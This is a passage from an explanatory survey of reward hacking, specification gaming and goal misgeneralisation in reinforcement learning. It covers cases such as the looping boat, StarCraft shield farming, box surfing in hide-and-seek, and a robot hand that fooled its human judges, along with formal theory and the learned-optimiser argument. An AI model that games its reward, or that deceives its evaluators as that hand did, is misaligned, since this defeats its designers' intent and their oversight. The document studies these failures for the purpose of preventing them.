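Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) report a very similar case with a simulated humanoid in *AI Finds A Way*. Sumeet Batra and colleagues were also collecting gaits with different amounts of foot contact, using a method that combines a search for variety with reinforcement learning. The task normally ends an episode once the torso drops below a set height, but they removed this limit to see what would happen. The humanoid immediately fell over and slid along by moving its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost never touching the ground.

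The missing height limit explains the result. Designers use this limit mainly to save computing time and make learning more stable, but it also enforced the unwritten rule that a humanoid should walk on its feet. Batra and colleagues removed it on purpose, so they counted the slide as a discovery. A designer who removed it only to let the robot practise getting up might not want the robot to slide.

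In a third example, from 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular electrical wave, from physical transistors and programmable switches. They left out the capacitors that normally set an oscillator's frequency. The score rewarded circuits for producing any measurable output, for oscillating near 25,000 cycles a second, and for keeping a steady frequency. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. It was acting as a radio receiver, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying signals from nearby computers.

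The score was part of the problem. It sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, or about 50 cycles at the target frequency, and some of the radio signals were steady for that long. It also rewarded amplified noise. Longer samples might have excluded this circuit, but not one that picked up a steadier signal. The researchers had also assumed that the circuit would generate its own wave, but they didn't enforce this. They tested the circuits on real hardware without a simulator, so hardware testing doesn't by itself prevent such results.

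### Two robots and a patch of food

Montes-Gonzalez's October 2026 study used a nearly aggregate score to find out when robots begin to communicate. Two simulated e-pucks, wheeled robots 74 millimetres across, had 60 seconds to find a circular patch of food in an arena 1 metre square. They could detect the food only when on top of it. Each could switch a signal on or off, and the other could sense the signal's direction and strength. Both robots in a pair had the same neural network.

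Fitness was the share of each trial that the robots spent over the food, averaged over both robots and six trials. They got no reward for signalling or for approaching the food or each other. Montes-Gonzalez reasoned that a bonus for signalling would make the signal part of the objective, so nobody could tell whether the robots signalled because it helped them or because it earned the bonus.

The table shows the time the best controllers spent over the food in 100 new trials. Trials in the large arena, which was 1.5 metres square, lasted 90 seconds and used separately evolved controllers.

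| Use of the signal | Small arena | Small arena, signal blocked | Large arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals when on the food | 58.8% | 46.0% | 55.1% |
| Signals almost always, with breaks on the food | 60.0% | 10.3% | 22.9% |
| No signal | 57.4% | 57.1% | 38.7% |
| No signal, with a compass pointing to the food | 92.8% | 92.8% | Not evolved |

Without a compass, two of the three runs in each arena evolved a signal that the partner used. With a compass, signalling had disappeared by generation 90. This is good evidence that the robots signalled because the signal gave the partner useful information. The 10.3% in the second row may exaggerate the signal's value, because a controller that evolved with a constant signal can fail when the signal stops. But the direction mattered, since scrambling it alone also cut the time to 20.3%.

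With only three runs for each main condition and one with the compass, all in simulation, the study can't show how often signalling evolves. The larger arena didn't make signalling more common, but it made the differences between strategies much bigger, and a near-constant signal was worse there than no signal.

Montes-Gonzalez also added built-in reflexes for exploring and for avoiding obstacles. Even when the priority of each reflex could evolve, the robots spent only about 36% of their time on the food. The reflexes interrupted the network's search, and the avoidance reflex treated the partner as an obstacle. A designer's assumptions about behavior can therefore restrict a robot through its controller, even when they are not part of the fitness score.

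### When every robot scores zero

The food task suits a sparse score because a random controller can succeed by accident. An e-puck can drive about 7.5 metres in a minute, and the patch is 20 centimetres wide in a 1-metre arena, so a robot driving aimlessly will often cross it. In harder tasks, every controller in the first generation may score zero, and selection then amounts to picking parents at random. Evolutionary roboticists call this the bootstrap problem. If one random controller in a million could do the task, a run of 5,700 controllers like Montes-Gonzalez's would have only about a 0.6% chance of including one.

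Incremental scores are the usual remedy. Matteini (2018), in *An overview on automatic design of robot controllers for complex tasks*, describes simulated predators that made little progress against fast prey but succeeded after training on a series of eight tasks that began with stationary prey. Nelson and colleagues object that the designer then chooses the path to the solution as well as the goal. They suggest using a tailored score only until some robots occasionally succeed, then switching to an aggregate score with competition between the robots.

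Novelty search replaces the task score with a measure of how much each controller's behaviour differs from behaviours the search has already produced. Kenneth Stanley had the idea while breeding pictures on a website, when a picture of an alien's face led to one of a car that he had not been trying to make. He developed the method with Joel Lehman. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2014) describes the score as the average distance to the most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones.

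Suppose a wall separates the delivery robot from the door, and the only way round starts by driving away from the door. If robots are scored on how close they finish to the door, one stuck against the wall scores higher than one that has got halfway round. Novelty search might instead score each robot by its average distance from the two nearest places where earlier robots finished. A robot that finishes 3 and 5 metres from those places scores 4, while one that stops at the wall, 10 centimetres from both, scores 0.1. The near side of the wall soon has few new finishing places left, so robots must finish elsewhere to score well.

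The designer still has to decide which differences in behaviour count. Finishing position works for a maze, but Gomes and colleagues note that novelty search can perform poorly when the range of possible behaviours is vast or includes differences irrelevant to the task. A robot could keep scoring by wandering in new ways without ever making a delivery. Gomes and colleagues therefore combined novelty with an ordinary fitness score in their experiments, which brings back some of the risk of a badly chosen score. Searching for variety can also produce unwanted behaviour, as it did with the elbow-walking robot and the hip-sliding humanoid.

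## When a reward term becomes a proxy objective

The robots that walked on their elbows or slid on their hips scored well in ways nobody had expected. Whether such behaviour is a discovery or a failure depends on how it ranks against the alternatives under the true objective, and that ranking may differ from the one under the written score.

Almost every reward term is a proxy from the start, and most do no harm. A term becomes a proxy objective when training can reach two policies, π and π′, where π′ has a higher written return but a lower true return than π, and correcting that term would make the written return rank them correctly.

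Four faults can cause such a reversal, and each calls for a different repair:

| Fault | On the delivery robot | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A missing term | Nothing in the reward concerns the parcel's condition, so the robot bounces down a flight of steps | Add a term |
| A wrong weight | A collision loses only 20 points, so the robot pushes through the crowd | Change the weight |
| A measurement that can move without the thing measured | The door's radio sensor detects the parcel from 2 metres away, so the robot stops outside the glass | Measure something else |
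| An environment that permits what the designer assumed impossible | The simulated hedge isn't solid, so the robot drives through it | Change the environment |

In the hedge example, the reward may be exactly right. Driving straight to the door is the best plan in a courtyard without a hedge, but it fails in the real courtyard, which has one.

A designer can't always fix a missing reward term by adding one. *Physical AI*, a survey from October 2026, notes that reward terms based on a simulator's state are easy to compute but don't protect conditions they don't measure. In its example, a computer can calculate the distance to an object from positions but needs other evidence to judge cleanliness. The designer of a cleaning robot may have to either leave cleanliness out of the reward or measure it badly.

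### The boat, the shields, the claw and the hiders

The best-known examples come from games and simulators, and they have changed as people retold them. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour. Sixteen were new and first-hand, and the rest came from the researchers' own publications and interviews.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. People play to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

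*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the points as a shaping reward. The points were the game's own score, which OpenAI used because it assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race.

The boat's reward lacked a term for finishing, but adding one might not have been enough if its weight was too small. Suppose a normal race scores 1,000 points and circling scores 1,200. Finishing then scores higher than circling only if it earns a bonus of more than 200 points. If the game ran for twice as long, circling would score 2,400 and the bonus would have to exceed 1,400. Dharna and colleagues think the boat would probably not have learned to circle without the lagoon, so the reward can't be judged apart from the course.

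The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge puts a separate learning agent in charge of each unit in a small battle. Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues rewarded the agents for damage to the enemy's health or shields. Protoss enemies regrow their shields, and the agents learned to leave these enemies alive, wait for the shields to recover and shoot them down again.

The fault here was in the measurement, because total damage can keep rising while the enemy gets no closer to defeat. Suppose an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shield. Killing it earns 150 points once, but the agents earn another 50 each time they let the shield regenerate and strip it again. The agent that rode its bicycle in circles exploited the same flaw, because it was rewarded for progress and not penalized for losing it. If the agents also lost a point for each point of shield the enemy regained, the cycle would earn nothing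 overall.

Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking anything.

A reward can also be based on human judgment. In a 2017 experiment, people watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the one that came closer to grasping an object. A model of their choices supplied the reward. OpenAI reports that the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. Someone had to notice the problem before it could be fixed, and it had fooled the people judging the clips.

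In a hide-and-seek game built by Bowen Baker and colleagues, agents exploited flaws in the environment. Hiders scored by staying out of sight and seekers by finding them. In early versions the floor had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it endlessly. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. Later, seekers climbed onto boxes and "surfed" them over the hiders' forts, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. Hiders got rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner at the right angle, which forced the ramps through the outer wall.

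The same training also produced the forts, the kind of strategy the researchers had hoped for. OpenAI counts six strategies and counterstrategies, including some the team had not known the environment supported. Forts and box-surfing both win the game, so the reward can't distinguish between them. The researchers preferred forts because they wanted strategies that a person might try.

How a case is classified can also depend on which repair the researchers choose. In other StarCraft experiments, the agents learned to run out of the area where they had control. The game's built-in AI, a fairly competent player, then took over and won the battles. The researchers fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary, so the case counts as an environmental fault. Dharna and colleagues note that if the researchers had penalized the handover instead, it would count as a flawed reward. The four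 faults are therefore best treated as a list of possible repairs.

### Simulated robots in 2026

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes three of the faults, all found while training one simulated humanoid to walk and lift its legs. At one stage Bora removed the penalty on turning the waist because it came from the settings of a robot with different hips. The waist then stayed at its 45-degree limit on every step. When a reward omits a joint, the joint's side effects on other terms determine its position. If those effects favour one direction even slightly, the joint moves that way until it reaches its limit.

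The usual statistics did not reveal the problem. The twisted robot fell in 2.8% of cases, compared with 5.3% after Bora corrected the fault. Its total reward was also higher, though that means less because the two versions had different reward functions. Bora eventually solved the problem by commanding a waist angle and rewarding the robot for matching it.

The second fault was that the velocity-tracking term penalised slow drift too weakly. When the commanded speed was zero, the term was exp(−v²/0.25), where v is the speed in metres per second. This curve is flat near zero, so a robot drifting at 0.2 m/s still gets 85% of the reward. If drifting makes balancing even slightly easier, some drift scores better than none. For example, if the benefit is worth 0.5v, the best speed is about 0.06 m/s. Bora added a penalty of 1.5v for zero commands only, which outweighs that benefit at any speed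 above zero. It cut the measured drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s.

The third fault was in a measurement outside the reward. Training moved on to a larger leg lift whenever the average error over ten joints was below 0.25 radians. The robot passed every check while keeping both feet on the ground. Its lifting hip missed the target by 1.03 radians (59 degrees), but the logged average was only 0.06 to 0.07. An error that large in one of ten joints, lasting 30% of the movement, adds only 0.03 to the average.

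Bora argues that such checks deserve as much suspicion as rewards, because training keeps whichever policy passes them. The measurements come from one simulated training run, so they show that these faults can occur but not how common they are.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) planted faults in its simulated tasks. In one, modelled on sensor failures in legged robots, the robot received a bonus of ten times its contact force whenever that force exceeded 400 and its speed exceeded 3.5, in the simulator's units. A policy trained with this bonus did worse on the original task than one trained without it.

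In another task, a robot arm could corrupt its own reward by holding still in a particular region. Random movement almost never revealed this, but a standard learning algorithm found it consistently when the arm's legitimate target happened to be inside the region. Extensive random testing can therefore miss a loophole that an agent later finds while learning its intended task.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

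These cases raise the question of whether a careful designer could write a proxy that is always safe to optimise. In 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a precise version of the question. Two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's average returns under the two rewards. In other words, some change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. Ties don't count.

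Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the written reward counts only the attic, the written reward and the owner's reward are a hackable pair, because cleaning only the attic scores higher on the written reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. If the written reward counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan, because a plan that scores higher on the written reward never cleans fewer rooms.

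This safety disappears once the robot can choose at random. Compare two policies:

| Policy | Written return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Clean all three rooms on 5 days in 12, otherwise nothing | 0.83 | 1.25 |

The written reward ranks the first policy higher, but the owner prefers the second. The number 5/12 comes from the method of proof. Both rewards rank cleaning everything best and cleaning nothing worst, so every other policy is worth the same as some mixture of the two, which cleans everything with some probability and otherwise cleans nothing. For cleaning only the attic, that probability is 1/2 under the written reward (1 point out of 2) and 1/3 under the true reward (1 out of 3). If the probability is between 1/3 and 1/2, such as 5/12, the two rewards disagree about whether the mixture is better than cleaning only the attic.

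Such a gap always exists unless both rewards assign every policy to the same mixture, in which case they rank all policies identically. This proves the theorem that, over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank the policies identically or one gives every policy the same score.

Restricting the policies helps only if the restriction is severe. Skalse and colleagues prove that the result still holds among near-optimal policies and among nearly deterministic ones. But with a finite set of policies, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward.

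The designer still has to find that proxy. Suppose the three rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3 points, but the written reward gives 1 for each. Cleaning the attic and bedroom then scores 2 and cleaning only the kitchen scores 1, although the kitchen is worth 3 and the other two rooms together are worth 2.5. The finite case applies to a designer who will install one of ten finished controllers and can test all ten, but not to training a neural network, which passes through a continuous range of policies.

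The theorem doesn't show how likely a reversal is or how much harm it does. Suppose the true cost of a collision in the courtyard is 1,000 points, and the designer writes 100:

| Policy | Written return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | 17.3 | 16.4 |
| Direct route | 16 | −2 |
| Toss a coin between the detour and standing still | 3.65 | 3.2 |

The pair is hackable because switching from the coin toss to the direct route raises the written return and lowers the true one. But the detour is best under both, so a robot that learns well will take it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict and that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to lead to hacking. They suggest that later work ignore small reversals and weight the others by how likely training is to encounter them.

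In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a definition that adds a baseline, which is a reference policy such as the controller already in use. The definition assumes that the written and true rewards are correlated in the situations this policy visits. Hacking occurs when optimising the written reward produces a policy with a lower true return than the reference. Switching the delivery robot to the direct route is therefore hacking if it currently takes the detour, but an improvement if it currently stands still, at −10.

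In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train against the worst true reward that a given correlation, r, allows. In effect, this multiplies the written return by r and subtracts √(1 − r²) times a measure of how far the new policy departs from the reference. These weights are 0.9 and 0.44 when r is 0.9, but 0.3 and 0.95 when r is 0.3, which keeps the policy very close to the reference. In five simulated environments, the method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Its guarantee covers only policies that stay within situations the reference policy visits, so it doesn't apply when a robot's new behavior takes it outside them.

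### Why the true return rises and then falls

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why this happens to a reward.

A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in that space, and a policy's return depends on how far along that direction it lies. Training moves the point roughly along the direction of the written reward until it reaches a face, and after that the point can only move along the face.

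Suppose a robot works at most five hours a day, spending x hours delivering parcels and y hours clearing snow. The true value of its day is x + 2y, but the designer swapped the weights and wrote the reward as 2x + y. The robot starts with one hour of each.

| Stage of training | Delivering | Clearing snow | Written return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 h | 1 h | 3 | 3 |
| The day is full | 3 h | 2 h | 8 | 7 |
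| End | 5 h | 0 h | 10 | 5 |

While the robot has spare time, doing more of either job raises both the written and the true return, so the wrong weights do little damage. Once its day is full, it can raise the written return only by shifting hours from snow clearing to deliveries, and each hour shifted lowers the true return by one point.

The true return doesn't always fall. If the true value were 2x + 1.5y, an hour of delivery would still be worth more than an hour of clearing, and both returns would rise until the end of training. In general, a fall is less likely when the angle between the two reward directions is small, and more likely the further training goes.

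Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments on small artificial tasks, such as grids and randomly generated environments, with randomly generated rewards. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The pattern is common under these conditions, but the figure isn't an estimate for robots, because people design robot rewards deliberately.

They also give a rule for stopping training early. The designer supplies θ, the largest plausible angle between the written and true rewards. Training stops when the gain in written return per unit of change in the policy drops below sin θ times the length of the written reward's direction.

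In the snow example, the angle is 37 degrees and the length is √5, or 2.24, so the threshold is 0.6 × 2.24, or 1.34. Each unit of change gains 2.24 until the day is full, then only 0.71 along the edge. Because 0.71 is below the threshold, training stops at three hours of delivery and two of clearing, just before the true return starts to fall.

The rule protects against every true reward within the angle, so it sacrifices reward unnecessarily when the proxy is better than feared. If clearing snow turned out to be worthless and only deliveries counted, stopping there would yield 3 points when 5 were available. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward but gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment. It also requires a reliable value of θ, because a designer who underestimates the angle may get no protection.

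### Larger networks and a blocked merge

In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt published an early systematic experiment on hand-written proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. Some proxies included the right goals but gave them the wrong weights. Others replaced a goal with a related quantity, or measured a goal over too small an area or too short a time. According to Skalse and colleagues, five of the nine proxies led to reward hacking.

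In the traffic case, the true objective was a short average journey time and the proxy was a high average speed. A learned policy controlled a car joining a motorway from a slip road. Suppose ten cars are driving at 20 metres per second, and letting one more join would slow all eleven to 15. If the joining car stops on the slip road instead, the average speed is 200 ÷ 11, or 18.2. Policies with small neural networks merged, but those with larger networks stopped and blocked the merge, which kept the average speed high while leaving the cars on the slip road stationary.

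Pan and colleagues varied network size, training length, action precision and observation noise. More capable agents often had higher proxy returns and lower true returns. In some cases the true return dropped sharply at a particular level of capability, as the agent switched strategies. Tests on the smaller networks would have given little warning, because their merging policy had good proxy and true returns.

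This complicates early stopping. In the geometric account, a single training run changes direction at some point, and an observer could stop it there. When a larger network goes straight to the blocking strategy, there may be no good intermediate policy to stop at.

### From imperfect rewards to dangerous optimisation

Many researchers conclude from such results that stronger optimisation is more dangerous. The argument needs five premises:

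1. Every written reward is a proxy.
2. What the proxy leaves out competes with what it includes.
3. Running down what it leaves out makes things worse than they were.
4. A stronger search gets closer to the proxy's maximum.
5. Nobody stops the search in time.

Some rewards seem to measure the task itself, as when a racing drone earns points for passing gates and completing laps. But a reward can cover the task and still leave out its surroundings, such as the rival that one drone forced into a gate. The assumption that a reward is only a proxy is safest for robots that share a space with people, and weakest in a closed game where people care only about the score.

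A theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which Neth restates in *Against Proxy Optimization*, supports the idea that omitted goods compete with included ones. The theorem assumes that resources are limited, that every valuable feature uses some of them, and that the proxy counts only some of the features. Under these conditions, optimising the proxy eventually drives every uncounted feature to its lowest possible level, because any resource still spent on one could go to a counted feature instead.

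The assumption that every feature uses resources the proxy could use instead does not always hold. Fu and colleagues' energy penalty made a walking robot's steps smoother and reduced foot slip, although the reward had no term for either. Omitted behaviors are more at risk when they take time or energy, as waiting for a pedestrian does.

Optimising a proxy can improve on the starting point even when it sacrifices something valuable. In Neth's example, the true value is the sum of two features and the proxy counts only one. Optimisation ends at a true value of about 4.25, which is better than a starting value of 4 but worse than one of 6. Neth therefore adds the condition that at least one omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that any world in which it falls to the minimum is worse than today's.

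An untrained robot that falls over immediately can hardly perform worse, so the condition is hard to meet. Meeting it is much more plausible when a learned system replaces one that already works. For example, the first version of ACAS X was safer than TCAS but reversed its advice far more often.

The claim about stronger search is nearly true by definition, and the traffic experiment illustrates it. But a weak search can also cause failures. Braun and colleagues' robot arm stopped touching its button even though the reward favoured pressing it, and a stronger search would have fixed this. More optimisation removes failures to learn but exposes faults in the reward, so its net effect depends on which of these problems a robot has more of.

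Finally, people can optimise the best available proxy, watch whether things are getting better or worse, and stop to revise the proxy when they get worse. Neth calls this strategy "chill optimization". It requires much less than a full measurement of the true objective, but somebody must look at more than the score. The StarCraft researchers saw the rewards rising and thought training was on course until they watched the battles. When things get worse quickly, as in the traffic case, there is even less time to react.

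Good results at one level of optimisation are therefore weak evidence of safety at a higher level, especially when the reward omits something valuable that takes time or energy and the robot is replacing something that already works. This doesn't mean that more training usually makes a robot worse.

### Whether the agent has done anything wrong

Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to a wrongly specified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. On this view, the boat that circled in the lagoon did its job correctly, and the designer made the mistake and has to fix it. Someone testing learning algorithms should even be pleased with the result, since the agent found a high score that people had missed.

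This diagnosis is right for the boat. A weaker algorithm would have hidden the fault without removing it. The diagnosis also explains why better algorithms need more accurate rewards. A poor algorithm may miss an intricate loophole and settle on something close to what the designer meant.

But "merely correct" describes only some of the failures. Skalse and colleagues note that reward hacking is not always optimal under the proxy. Training can settle on a policy that neither does what the designer wanted nor earns the highest score. Even when the reward is correct, the agent can learn to pursue something else, and no change to the formula would fix that.

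Even a careful designer can get a reward wrong, so blaming the designer can be misleading. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) traces wrong rewards to two ordinary limits: people hold mistaken beliefs about what the agent can do, and they can't work out all the consequences of a reward. The hide-and-seek researchers didn't know that an agent could surf on a box, so they had no reason to forbid it. Dharna and colleagues report that experienced developers expect most reward functions to contain loopholes, and they advise against trusting a new one even after extensive testing.

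## When the agent learns a different objective

Suppose a designer gets the reward right and trains the delivery robot in thousands of simulated courtyards, all with the door at the north end. Going to the door and going to the north end then earn the same return. If the robot learns to go north, nobody will notice until it works in a courtyard with its door on the east side, where it will still steer around pedestrians but will wait at the north wall instead of the door.

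This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward in training. People use "proxy objective" both for this and for a badly written reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two by whether the bad behaviour still scores well on the written reward. The boat that circled in its lagoon outscored human players, so its reward was wrong. The robot at the blank wall scores −10, the same as if it had never moved, so its reward was right but it learned the wrong objective.

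A low score can also mean that the agent has lost its skills. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) turned one agent's view upside down, and it got stuck.

| Failure | Skills in the new situation | Score on the written reward | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward | Kept | High | Rewrite the reward |
| Wrong learned objective | Kept | Low | Train in situations where the two objectives differ |
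| Lost skill | Lost | Low | Train in more varied conditions |

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the failures can also occur together. A robot whose collision penalty is too low could push through a crowd on its way to the wrong wall.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

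The agent still picked up many coins by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only be due to better dodging. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, their agent's score hardly changed. A 59% success rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent is pursuing the coin.

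The agent might have learned to reach the wall or just to move right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it got there. The agent also had a critic, a second network that estimates future reward during training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and whether the coin was visible made no discernible difference to it. So the critic had learned to use the wall as a substitute for the coin, while the network that chose the agent's actions had learned to move right.

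In another test, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem is an error only if the designer meant shape.

A third agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to collect the pictures of keys that showed what it was carrying.

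Varying the goal object's position during training helped, but the amount of variation needed differed between tasks. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues found that varying its position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But an agent trained to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across a fairly large region.

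Shah and colleagues also describe a case that arose unintentionally. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and it learned to follow an expert bot that did. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and scored far worse than random movement. It kept following the bot even though it could observe that it was losing points. The researchers acknowledge that they built many of their other examples to show the effect, so the collection doesn't show how common it is.

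### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary training can accept a policy with the wrong objective if the situations that would expose it are rare enough. Suppose one training courtyard in 200 has its door somewhere other than the north end. A robot that always goes north scores −10 there instead of 18, but this lowers its average return by only 0.14 points. Training that stops within 1% of the best return could therefore accept this policy. The proof does not show that this is likely.

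Their remedy is to train on the situations with the most regret, meaning those where the robot's return falls furthest short of the best achievable. Courtyards with the door elsewhere then keep appearing until the robot learns to look for the door. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than randomly varying the training situations, though they sometimes failed. The approach assumes that the simulator can produce situations that expose the wrong objective and that the reward is correct in them.

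Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what agents learn when training has more than one stage. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them with one target first and another later, and then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. When they gave each object a single score for each agent, the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of unseen pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, although they had never had to choose between two targets during training.

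Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents kept preferences from the first training stage through the second. When the two targets shared a feature, reversing their order could change the final preferences considerably. A robot taught in stages may therefore retain preferences from early training in its final policy, although these results come only from small mazes.

The clearest result on a physical robot involves learning from demonstrations instead of reward. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), an arm had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls usually had a white background. When tested against white, the arm often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, making the upper book fall, and it succeeded only 44% of the time. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised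 the success rate to 84%.

Robots that take spoken or written instructions have a similar weakness. If a kettle in view nearly always appears with the instruction to lift the kettle, a policy can ignore the words and still fit its training data. *APT* (2026) proves that ignoring the instruction increases training error by no more than the uncertainty about the instruction that remains given the scene. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) cites tests by Fang and colleagues in which such robots reverted to familiar behaviour after the instruction changed.

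Success rates alone can't show how a policy failed. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), swapping the positions of objects cut success to 0% on all five tasks, for both a policy learned from demonstrations and a version improved by reinforcement learning. An arm that reaches directly for the old position and an arm that flails would both score zero. None of these studies shows a physical robot that learned the wrong objective from a correct hand-written reward.

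### What a collision penalty might teach

The same ambiguity affects penalties and constraints. As an illustration, suppose the delivery robot trains with a correct collision penalty of 100 in a courtyard where the crowd always stays in the middle. It learns to take the detour. It may have learned to avoid people, to keep the reading of its proximity sensor low, or to stay on a familiar path. All three produce the same training score, but they come apart when something changes:

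| Change | Avoids people | Avoids a high sensor reading | Keeps to the familiar path |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crowd moves to the edge | Crosses the empty middle | Crosses the empty middle | Drives into the crowd |
| Someone the sensor can't detect stands on the detour | Goes around, using its camera | Hits the person | Hits the person |
| Blowing leaves trigger the sensor | Drives on | Stops | Drives on |

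Replacing the penalty with a limit on collisions would not distinguish the three policies, because all of them meet the limit in training. Whether the reward or the learned objective is at fault also depends on how the designer counts collisions. If the simulator records every contact, the agent is penalized for hitting the undetected person, so the learned objective is at fault. If the penalty is calculated from the proximity sensor, the agent loses no points for the same collision, so the reward is at fault.

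An experiment by Shah and colleagues comes close to this case. An agent in a grid gained a point for each apple, lost one whenever a monster caught it, and could pick up shields that destroyed monsters on contact. It trained in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields made sense. In episodes of 200 steps, the same agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields instead of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included time after the danger had passed, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200.

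Reward functions learned from people can have the same fault. *GIFT* (2026) gives the example of a person who shows a robot how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. The robot may infer that it should avoid laptops, when the person meant that it should keep liquids away from anything water can damage.

### Training that produces its own optimiser

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, argue that an agent might hold an objective of its own in a more literal sense. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible plans or actions for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap holds water in because its designer optimised it, but the cap itself searches for nothing. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

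1. Training keeps whatever internal procedure performs well.
2. In varied environments, a procedure that searches for a plan on the spot can outperform stored habits, so training may produce one.
3. That search needs an internal objective, which training can judge only by the behaviour it produces.
4. An objective that matches the reward in training but not elsewhere can therefore survive, and the agent will pursue it competently in new situations.

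They support the second step with a simple model. Training has P units of effort to spread over N different situations. It can spend f of them on building an ability to search, which then contributes x units in every situation. The total for each situation is

(P − f)/N + x

If P is 1,000, f is 500 and x is 10, searching gives 60 units and pure habit gives 100 with 10 situations. With 1,000 situations, searching gives 10.5 units and pure habit gives 1.

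Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected people's ancestors for passing on their genes but produced brains with aims of their own, so that some people decide not to have children. They call the analogy evocative but don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. They mention that evolution selects DNA, which shapes a brain indirectly, whereas training sets the strength of each connection in a network. The indirect route may favour compact general methods such as search.

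When they wrote, nobody had shown that ordinary training produces search. Bush, Chung and colleagues later found it in an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The agent had no built-in planner, yet the researchers located plans inside its network and changed its behaviour by altering them. This supports the second step but doesn't show that the agent's objective differed from its reward.

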